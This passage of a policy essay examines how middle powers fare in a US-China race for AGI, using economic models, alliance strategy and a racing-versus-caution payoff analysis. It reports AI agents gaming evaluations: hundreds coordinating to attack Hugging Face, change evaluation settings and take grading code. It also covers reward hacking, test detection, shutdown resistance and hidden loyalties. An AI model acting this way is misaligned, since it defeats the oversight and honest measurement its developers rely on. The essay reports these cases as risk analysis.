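In his model, a country must pay for foreign AI agents with tradable goods, which it can sell abroad. Suppose it produces tradable goods worth 30. Its people spend 30 percent of their income on tradable goods, 50 percent on local services that AI could perform, and 20 percent on work that only humans can do, such as personal care. Without foreign agents, national income is 30 ÷ 0.30 = 100. If local service firms start paying a tenth of their revenue to a foreign AI supplier, that takes 5 percent of all spending, and income falls to 30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86.

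A payment of 5 percent reduces income by 14 percent because the people who lose work also spend less at home. To undo the loss, the country would have to produce 17 percent more tradable goods. These figures apply only if wages have already fallen as far as workers will accept. If wages could fall further, exporters would hire some of the people who lost work, and the loss would be smaller.

People might still be able to buy more, because agents make services cheaper. This depends on how much of the saving the supplier keeps. Suppose a task costs 100 when a person does it and 10 when an agent does. A supplier that keeps 80 percent of the saving charges 82, while one that keeps 20 percent charges 28.

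Levy Yeyati calculates that in an economy like Brazil's, further use of agents in local services reduces the country's real value added when the supplier's share is above about 15 percent, even if the agents cost almost nothing to run. For exporters, the threshold is about 66 percent, because cheaper production lets them sell more abroad and earn the money to pay for the agents. A government could therefore welcome foreign AI in its export industries and be more careful with it elsewhere. He also warns that as people lose the skills to do the work themselves, going back to human labor becomes more expensive, so the supplier can charge more when the contract is renewed.

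His accounts for Brazil predate generative AI, and nobody has measured how much of the saving suppliers keep. Athey and Scott Morton (2025) suggest that a single supplier would keep a large share. They find that a monopolist typically charges as much as it can without making firms go back to human workers, and raises its access fees if a government caps its usage fees. Forethought is more hopeful, because the makers of general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small part of the value those technologies create, and several companies may sell similar AI. Both views could be right, since Forethought is describing a competitive market rather than a monopoly.

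### Why poor countries could lose the usual way up

Countries such as South Korea and China grew rich partly by exporting goods made by low-wage workers. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a 2021 warning by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could undermine this strategy. Call centres in the Philippines and software firms in India are exposed first, because they already deliver their work electronically. Factories would follow if robots became cheaper than the lowest-paid workers.

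Some countries would be hurt even if AI replaced no workers at home. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) looks at countries where money from relatives abroad makes up at least a tenth of national income. If a country got 20 percent of its income this way and AI cut the amount migrants send by a quarter, it would lose 5 percent of its income. Its government could do little about this, because the migrants' jobs are in other countries.

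The gains could be large too. A village that has never had a doctor has more to gain from an AI doctor than a city with good hospitals does. New models reach poor countries much faster than earlier technologies did, and Coefficient Giving's essay mentions its author's friend in Benin, who uses ChatGPT all the time. Cerutti and colleagues point to Kenya's M-Pesa, which brought mobile payments to people who had never had a bank account.

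Even so, a poor country that always adopted AI late could lose most of its relative weight in trade and diplomacy. Coefficient Giving uses an estimate by Korinek and Donghyun Suh that a fully automated economy would grow about 18 percent a year. At that rate, a country ten years behind the leader would be 5.2 times poorer.

### Rules written abroad

Countries that use foreign AI also import the choices its makers have built into it. *Caught in the AI crossfire* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026), which gives a Latin American view, argues that models trained mostly on English texts and Western law may neglect Indigenous languages and describe the region's politics in terms borrowed from elsewhere. The harm is gradual and hard to prove, and it would grow if schools, newspapers and ministries all relied on the same two or three models.

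The June order showed that a government can overrule a company within hours, although Newman (2026), in *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, argues that private companies, more than states, now write the rules of the AI era. Middle powers can regulate what companies sell in their markets. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American companies behave, but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". A threat to keep a product out works only if the country can do without it, and a country would find it very hard to do without AGI.

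The superpowers are also forming groups of allied and partner countries. The American one, Pax Silica, covers supply chains for chips, minerals and AI, and has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both. In August, Reuters reported on a draft US State Department letter that would tell countries they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with America's. It isn't publicly known whether the department sent the letter. Brookings points out that the wording is broad enough to cover a project that Europe and Japan might set up without China. CNAS advises Washington to do nearly the opposite and offer AGI alternatives that don't unnecessarily limit other countries' choices.

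### Wars and accidents that start elsewhere

A country can stay out of the race and still suffer from it. A war over Taiwan would endanger Japan and South Korea directly, because American forces have bases there, and would deprive almost every economy of chips. Fallout, refugees and the collapse of trade after a nuclear war would reach countries that had never taken sides.

If a state lost control of its AI and the AI spread through networks, it would reach other countries too. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, made a similar point about cyber risk in July, when he said that "no country can seal itself off" from today's cross-border systems.

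Third countries have a stronger interest in caution than either racer because they share the risk but would not get the benefits of winning. But they have little say in how much risk the racers take, and they may be too afraid of the leading country to speak up, as Brazil was in one of the AI Futures exercises.

### Staying close to the leader

Most American allies will probably try to keep their access to advanced models by being useful to the United States. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) considers alignment with one superpower the most coherent choice for many middle powers. It also advises them to specialise in one or two areas and offer what they do there in exchange for guaranteed long-term access.

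Forethought's version of this plan is the most ambitious, and is written for democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. It assumes that American companies will probably develop superintelligence, and that the United States could eventually produce as much as 99 percent of world output. In the first stage, middle powers make sure that the United States would lose something by abandoning them. They host data centres in return for guaranteed access, buy shares in AI companies, and support American foreign policy. They also keep open the option of siding with China, because they could not bargain without an alternative.

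The second stage is a safeguard in case the first fails. Middle powers would demand that the United States build its superintelligence to refuse any order to attack or subjugate them. This promise would be binding only if Washington could not retrain the system, replace it or switch it off. The author admits that this would mean permanently handing political and military power to an AI, which Americans might consider insane. Any mistake in the system's design would also be impossible to correct, so the first stage is the only part a government could sensibly start on now.

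The European critic Caffarra argues in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that tying European industry to American AI companies would deepen Europe's dependence. France doesn't control a model hosted in a French data centre if the model's owner can disable it from California. Hosting would help more if the contract let the host keep a working copy of the model, but few companies would agree to that.

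### Using models that nobody can take back

Open-weight models avoid this problem, since a country that has downloaded one can keep running it. Brookings describes Chinese open models as near the frontier and very cheap, and sees little point in spending heavily to reproduce them. Jane Munga writes for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that African developers choose between American and Chinese models on practical grounds of affordability, access and agency. In her view, Washington is racing China to the frontier but overlooking a second race over whose AI the rest of the world uses.

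Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests separating tasks that need frontier AI from those for which "good enough" AI will do. An open model six months behind can translate school books or help a nurse as well as the best model can. But it may not be able to protect a power grid, because Chinese open models are further behind in hacking than in general ability.

A country that relies on an open model also needs chips to run it, and depends on someone continuing to publish newer models. If a Chinese company developed AGI, Beijing could use its new export rules to keep the weights in China. Other countries would still have the last open model, but it would fall further behind each month.

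Infrastructure can bring dependence too. Leicht worries in *The Awareness Gap* that countries which prepare too late will accept Chinese-built AI infrastructure on poor terms, as some did with roads and ports. Belli's *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026) treats the ability of systems to work together as one of three pillars of a country's independence. A ministry that can move its data and software to another supplier within weeks is less dependent on any one supplier.

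Singapore has gone further than most countries by serving as a neutral hub for both American and Chinese firms, according to *How Middle Powers Can Navigate the AI Duopoly* (Low, 2025). Few countries could copy this approach because most lack Singapore's wealth and position in trade, and it works only as long as both superpowers tolerate neutrality.

### What Europe's factories would cost

The EU wants its own computing power. On July 30, 2026, the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large data centres. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, about half of it from the EU, and hope to attract at least €20 billion from private investors.

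Five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI. Europe's whole programme, at €30 billion (about $35 billion), equals about 18 days of that spending. Brookings adds that the planned public contribution has shrunk since the EU announced the programme in February 2025, and that member states have competed over where to put the data centres.

The comparison is fair if the aim is to train a frontier model. It matters less if the aim is to keep essential services running during a cut-off, which takes far fewer chips, though most of those chips would still be American designs. Japan has the same problem with its Noetra project, which 44 companies and organisations have joined. The project is building models for robots and factories and plans to run them on about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which the US government has legal power over.

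South Korea shows how far a determined middle power can get. According to its science ministry, Koreans produced eight of the notable AI models that Epoch AI listed for 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China. None of the Korean models is as good as the best American or Chinese ones, but building them has given the country people who know how to build more.

### Pooling money and talent

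Several countries together could do more. In an interview summarised by Reed, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that allied democracies should build frontier models together, at a cost of about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, or about 18 percent of what the five American companies are spending. If the group spent the money better than its rivals, it might reach a position some way behind the frontier, but it would not take the lead.

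In a co-written essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Leicht also argues nearly the opposite, that middle powers should not try to build frontier AI and should instead compete to adapt AI to their governments and economies. Which advice is better depends on whether the leader will keep selling access. A country without access has nothing to adapt, but one with reliable access gains more from using AI well than from building a second-rate copy, which fits Ding's history of earlier technologies.

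Brookings proposes a middle course in which Europe, Japan and South Korea share the expensive parts of AI development, such as large training runs. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids and railways, where governments may refuse a Chinese system whatever its price. They would have to be selective, since China already accounts for 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots. Even this would cost several hundred billion dollars, and existing European and national programmes can plausibly raise only tens of billions. The EU could borrow the difference, but its members would have to agree unanimously on parts of the budget.

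In *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), Chatham House urged Britain in October to promote such cooperation. Pooling would take years to produce results, so a coalition that starts after a superpower has AGI will be too late to affect the outcome.

### Leverage over machines and memory

The superpowers depend on other countries too. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies lead in the fast memory that AI chips need. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) recommends finding such chokepoints because they are valuable in almost every future. They matter most if progress is fast and cheap alternatives fall far behind the best models, a combination the article calls "Chokepoint World". The United States would then have the means and the motive to restrict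 access to the best models.

A Dutch embargo, like a blockade of Taiwan, would do less damage the closer it came to AGI. It would also take effect more slowly than a blockade, because chip factories could keep using the machines they already had.

Forethought suggests extending this leverage with "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington broke its word. The leading country would be unlikely to accept that unless it badly needed its allies' chips. The switches would also be a tempting target for Russian or Chinese hackers.

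Washington could also retaliate against an embargo. Its export rules already cover some foreign chip-making equipment that contains American technology, and the Netherlands and South Korea both rely on American military protection. Brookings advises against using supplies as a weapon at all and would rather they serve as a quiet reason for both sides to show restraint. That seems more realistic for a small ally.

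If China got AGI first, the Netherlands could not threaten to stop selling it the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines, because China already cannot buy them. The Netherlands could only offer to start selling them, which the United States would try hard to prevent.

### One leader or two rivals

Third countries have good economic reasons to want two rivals near parity. Competition would force each supplier to let customers keep more of the saving, so the price in the earlier example would fall from about 82 towards 28. A government that lost access to one supplier could also turn to the other. Forethought adds that if one state dominated the world and its political system failed, everyone would be affected, whereas several strong states could try different ways of governing a society with AGI.

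These benefits disappear if each superpower forbids its customers to deal with the other, because each bloc then has a single supplier and its members pay monopoly prices. The draft State Department letter is a small step in that direction.

The case for a single leader is mainly about survival. Two rivals near parity are more likely to fight, to cut corners on safety and to hand decisions to machines for fear of falling behind. Stopping the spread of a dangerous technology, such as an engineered virus, is also harder when two states must both enforce the ban. Rendall and colleagues describe how superintelligence could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy under one of them. A hierarchy might be peaceful, and small countries have sometimes lived well under a dominant power. But they could not remove a leader that turned against them, so their safety would depend on its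 restraint, and perhaps on its form of government.

This case compares a world with a single leader to a world at parity, but leaves out the transition between them. A single leader can emerge only by pulling ahead of a nuclear-armed rival, which would have the most reason to attack while it was falling behind. Countries near Taiwan would be in the greatest danger then. Parity is also most dangerous before AGI, when both sides are rushing, and could become safer afterwards if each side kept a secure deterrent.

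Most third countries would be better off with two AI suppliers that are not racing than with one dominant power or two rivals that fear each other. They can't bring this about alone, but a country that keeps buying from both sides makes a monopoly less valuable to whoever wins it, and a country that can manage for a few months without either supplier is harder to recruit into a bloc.

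## Whether it matters which state is first

American politicians often describe the race for AGI as a contest between good and evil. In June 2026 Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the United States the "superhero" and China the "supervillain", and Senator Jim Banks called the contest a "moral race", according to Quaggin's *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026). Many people in China are just as worried about an American victory. Both groups assume that the winner will control its AGI and gain great power over everyone else.

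### Why an authoritarian leader could be worse

In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued strongly against a Chinese victory in the AGI race. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police officers and officials, who could refuse orders or join a coup. He expected a dictator with superintelligence to need far fewer of them. Robots could do the policing, AI could watch each citizen for signs of dissent, and near-perfect lie detectors could find disloyal officials. He feared that such a dictatorship could be permanent, unlike any before it, and that it might impose its will on other countries.

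Only part of this argument depends on which state is first. A government can use AGI to watch its own citizens even if a rival had it earlier. If the United States developed AGI in January and China in July, the Chinese police could start using it in July. An American lead would prevent this only if the United States could keep China from ever getting AGI, which would take a decisive advantage. Coercing other countries, however, does depend on having something they lack.

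CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), by Bill Drexel, argues that the United States should seek decisive technical superiority, for reasons that do not depend on superintelligence. Drexel thinks China already has an edge in using AI to strengthen the state. Its government is by far the biggest buyer of AI for surveillance and control, and its purchases support an industry that also sells abroad. He also considers China's safety culture deficient. He expects standards to fall in areas such as autonomous weapons and human genetic engineering if the two countries are nearly equal and Beijing will not cooperate.

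Drexel argues that it matters who leads even if no country dominates, because the leading country has more influence over how others use the technology. But he says that American companies abroad often accommodate authoritarian uses of AI, and that the United States has no clear idea of how AI could strengthen democracy. Better models would not fix either problem. He rated the chances of cooperation on catastrophic risks as medium-low, which fits the 2026 talks, where the two governments agreed to set up a warning channel but accepted no limits.

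Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also fears a Chinese lead but wants AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

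Amodei argued that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much time as they lead China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. He expected those projects to run risks that American companies are carefully preventing. He thought that if the Chinese projects succeeded anyway, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) would greatly reduce the danger, but the American lead is only about four to eight months. He would make up the difference with restrictions on chips, computing power and models, which he believes would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years. The slowdown he wants depends on either those restrictions working or China agreeing to slow down too.

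Amodei repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and outlined a law that would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says the company focuses on the Chinese Communist Party because it considers that regime the most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarian rule.

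Critics attacked the September essay from opposite sides. Leavy (2026) called the slowdown "a gift to China". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition is dangerous but objected to letting AI companies regulate themselves. He pointed out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A general slowdown might shrink Anthropic's lead, while restrictions on Chinese competitors would clearly help it. This interest does not make Amodei's claims about China false, but it is a good reason to check them carefully.

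### How American dominance looks from China

The Chinese government responded to Amodei's essay within two days. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said fear-mongering and vicious competition served no one's interest and called for open development of AI "for good and for all". ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that an editorial in the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China's commerce ministry had already accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry".

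Chinese scholars disagree about how dangerous an American lead would be. Huang Ping of the Chinese University of Hong Kong (Shenzhen) calls the race a "knockout game" in which China could lose its technological sovereignty and national security, according to Zhou's *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’* (2026). He also warns that falling behind could weaken China's position towards Taiwan. He wants Beijing to fund AI talent in unconventional ways, move basic research from state universities to leading companies, and back open-source AI against costly American models. Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong is less worried because he thinks China's strengths in energy and industry could erode the American lead, Chow reports in *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid ‘structural challenges’* (2026).

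Others question American motives. In People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says that Amodei wants to protect his company from Chinese open models. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, finds it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what Beijing's help with safety would consist of if Washington wants that help but restricts Beijing's access to computing power.

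Some of the strongest fears are about American companies. In September, a personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, went viral in China. He imagined a future in which a few technology companies control most resources and everyone else has only weak AI. He wrote that Anthropic controlling AGI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) calls this comparison abhorrent. Liu says he works at DeepSeek because it gives its models away. In the same post, he cut short a passage about a communist future because he feared the censors would block it, and Amodei worries about exactly this kind of control.

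Zhang thinks Chinese observers misread American motives. A well-travelled Chinese acquaintance of Zhang's could hardly believe that Amodei supports export controls simply because he prefers democracy to authoritarian rule. Political analysts in Beijing tend to look for commercial motives or a coordinated plot, and often miss sincere conviction. This makes it harder for the United States to reassure China, because an American promise to use AGI well may sound like an attempt to hide other motives.

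The Chinese statements are self-interested too, since a country that is behind benefits from open models and free trade in chips. But the fear behind them is reasonable. Chinese citizens can't vote in American elections, so American democracy protects them only indirectly. Britain and France had elected parliaments while they ruled colonial empires, and in 1954 the United States helped overthrow Guatemala's elected president. In June 2026, Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, even those in allied countries.

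A democracy in the lead would still probably be safer for other countries than an authoritarian state. Journalists, courts and opposition parties can expose what a government does abroad, and voters can remove it. Those checks work slowly and mainly protect citizens at home, so they are a better reason to prefer an American lead than to treat one side as the hero.

### From a better model to domination

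In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He argues that having the best model does not put drones in the air, and that a benchmark lead may disappear with the next release.

Bauschard would judge a lead by what one side can do that the other cannot counter. If China could attack American weapons through their software, and American systems could neither detect nor stop the attack, the danger would be serious even if China's models were worse at everything else. This test is more useful than a general ranking, and it can also support Amodei's argument. China has more of the industry needed to make drones than the United States does, so better Chinese AI could quickly matter in drone warfare. Even then, dominating a nuclear-armed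 democracy would be much harder than defeating it in a local war.

Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's warning that AI may escape human control, because when Amodei discusses China he treats AI as a tool the state controls. This criticism is only partly fair, since Amodei does expect Chinese projects to run alignment risks. Still, China could use AI to dominate other countries only if its developers managed to control it, and Amodei fears that American developers might not manage to do so.

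### Who would hold power inside the leading state

The argument for a democracy developing AGI first assumes that it would remain a democracy afterwards. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar question this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). To take power illegally today, a plotter needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep working and most other people not to resist. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, the plotter no longer has to persuade them.

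They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state could replace people in the armed forces and government with AI systems that are loyal only to him.
- Someone who helps build the AI could give it a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to the later systems it helps to design.
- A small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

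The plotter could therefore be a company executive or a president. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to test models for hidden loyalties, and to build military AI that refuses illegal orders and that no single person controls. They also want several institutions to have access to the most capable systems, so that a court or legislature would have AI as good as the government's.

All of this is speculative, because no one has used AI to take over a country. But a race would make these safeguards harder to keep. A secret government programme would give a few people access to the strongest AI, and courts and legislators could not easily check what those people had built into it. An American crash programme might therefore weaken the institutions that make an American victory preferable.

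In China one party already controls the army, the courts and the press, so there are fewer checks to lose. Yet the party's leaders depend on officials and officers who could turn against them. AGI could let one person rule without the party, which gives senior party members their own reason to fear it.

### If nobody controls the first AGI

It would matter much less which state is first if neither could control what it built. Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told a congressional committee that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived". He still wanted the United States to outcompete China commercially and militarily, but thought it should be open to a verified agreement on superintelligence.

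Rendall and colleagues see three risks in a race. The United States could lose, and the race could provoke a war that might turn nuclear. Earlier arms races carried both risks. The third risk is that people could lose control of AI altogether, whichever country was ahead. This risk is new, and they consider it potentially far worse.

Their explanation begins with how developers train AI. Developers reward a model for results that stand in for what they want, and a capable model often finds unintended ways to earn the reward. Good behaviour in training also reveals little about why the model behaves well, since many goals could produce it. Frontier models can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the model has more resources and is not switched off, so a model with the wrong goal might resist correction even if it were not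 hostile to people.

Besides adding to the pressure to cut corners, a race would encourage secrecy, so developers would learn less from one another's failures. The least cautious developer might then decide the outcome for everyone. If ten projects each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one would make that mistake (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

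Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or higher. Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and concluded that nobody could be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

OpenAI was supposed to be keeping its agents isolated from one another when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. According to OpenAI's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, five agents also ran commands on the company's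 research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

In September another OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

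Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, and the agents' actions seemed aimed at raising their scores more than at gaining power. But hundreds of them worked together on an attack nobody had asked for, and their developer failed to prevent it. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is arguing for a slowdown, so the incident is better evidence than his forecast.

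Both incidents happened at a leading American company, and Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe ones at Anthropic. These incidents weaken his claim that American companies are carefully preventing the risks that Chinese projects would run. They don't prove that Chinese companies are safer, since Chinese models are less capable and the companies may disclose less about their failures.

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, about 6 percent of a six-month lead, so a leader can pause briefly and stay ahead. Aschenbrenner hoped that a large American lead would allow much longer pauses. Such a lead could provoke an attack, as Katzke and Futerman argued, and Washington would also have to choose to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

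### A comparison in numbers

Suppose a state assigns a value of 1 to its own success, meaning that it develops AGI first and keeps it under control. It assigns R to the same success by its rival, and 0 to a loss of control, whichever state causes it. If R is 0.9, the rival's success is nearly as good for the state as its own, and if R is 0, it is as bad as a loss of control.

| | If the state is cautious | If the state races |
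|---|---|---|
| Chance of being first | 50% | 70% |
| Risk that the first AGI escapes control | 10% | 20% |
| Value of being first with control | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| Value of the rival being first with control | 0.5 × 0.9 × R = 0.45R | 0.3 × 0.8 × R = 0.24R |
| Total | 0.45 + 0.45R | 0.56 + 0.24R |

Racing adds 0.11 to the value of being first but takes 0.21R from the value of the rival's success. Racing is therefore the better choice only if R is below 0.11 ÷ 0.21, or about 0.52. A government that set R at 0.1 would get 0.58 by racing and 0.50 by being cautious. If it set R at 0.9, it would get 0.78 by racing and 0.86 by being cautious.

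Aschenbrenner's fears imply a very low R. Someone who expects the follower to catch up within a year and keep a secure nuclear deterrent should set R much higher, even if they strongly dislike the rival's government. Liu's blog post suggests that some people in China would give an American company's success a very low value. If both states have a low R and both race, each again has a 50 percent chance of being first, but the risk of losing control is higher. As in the RAND game, both would be better off if both were cautious.

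These numbers are only illustrative. Changing one of them at a time moves the threshold a good deal:

| Change to the example | Racing pays if R is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.52 |
| Racing adds 5 percentage points of risk instead of 10 | 0.74 |
| Racing adds 20 percentage points of risk | 0.17 |
| Racing raises the chance of being first to only 60% | 0.23 |
| Racing raises the chance of being first to 90% | 0.73 |
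| The rival's AGI always has a 30% risk of escaping control | 0.79 |

The extra risk from racing affects the answer most. If racing added no risk, it would be worthwhile for any R below 1. If it raised the risk above about 36 percent, it would not be worthwhile even if the rival's success were as bad as losing control. Better odds of winning have less effect. Even if racing made victory certain, a state with an R above 0.78 should still be cautious.

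The last row of the table represents Amodei's belief that Chinese projects would be less careful. If he is right, it matters more that the more careful state wins, and the case for racing is stronger. But a race might make the rival even less careful. If racing raised the rival's risk from 30 to 40 percent, the threshold would fall from 0.79 to 0.65.

Nobody knows how much risk racing adds, and the incidents at OpenAI don't measure it. Two people could agree completely about the Chinese government and still disagree about whether to race if one thinks racing adds 5 percentage points of risk and the other thinks it adds 20.

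### Why the follower should want the leader to be safe

A follower benefits greatly if the leader can control its AGI. Suppose the leader has a 70 percent chance of being first, each state's AGI has a 20 percent risk of escaping control, and the follower sets R at 0.5. Cutting the leader's risk to 10 percent is worth 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.035 to the follower. Cutting the follower's own risk by the same amount is worth 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The cut in the leader's risk is worth slightly more because the leader will probably be first.

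This interest disappears if the follower expects the leader to crush it, because with an R of 0 it gains nothing from making the leader's AGI safer. A leader that wants its rival's help with safety therefore has to make second place tolerable, for example by leaving the follower's nuclear deterrent alone.

The follower should also be careful about sabotaging the leader. A cyberattack on the leader's data centres might damage the systems that monitor its AI, and a leader that lost months might skip tests to make up the time. Either could cause the loss of control that would harm both countries.

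Sharing safety methods is more promising. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence. They compare sharing these methods to the United States' decision during the Cold War to give the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If one state solved part of the alignment problem and shared the solution, others would probably adopt it.

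The leader would mainly worry that its methods might also help the follower catch up. Suppose sharing them cut the follower's risk from 20 to 10 percent but improved its chance of being first. With an R of 0.5, sharing would benefit the leader if the follower's chance rose by less than about 4 percentage points. The limit would be 30 points with an R of 0.8 and about 1 point with an R of 0.2.

Both states are most likely to benefit from methods that make AI safer without making it much more capable. Examples include incident reports, ways to isolate models from the internet and tests for hidden loyalties. Methods that make a model follow instructions better are harder to share. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced in 2017 partly as safety research, later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success.

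The follower might also suspect that a method from its rival was a trick. Publication would help, because Chinese and American researchers could test each other's methods on their own models before relying on them. Neither government would have to lift its controls on chips or let inspectors into its data centres.
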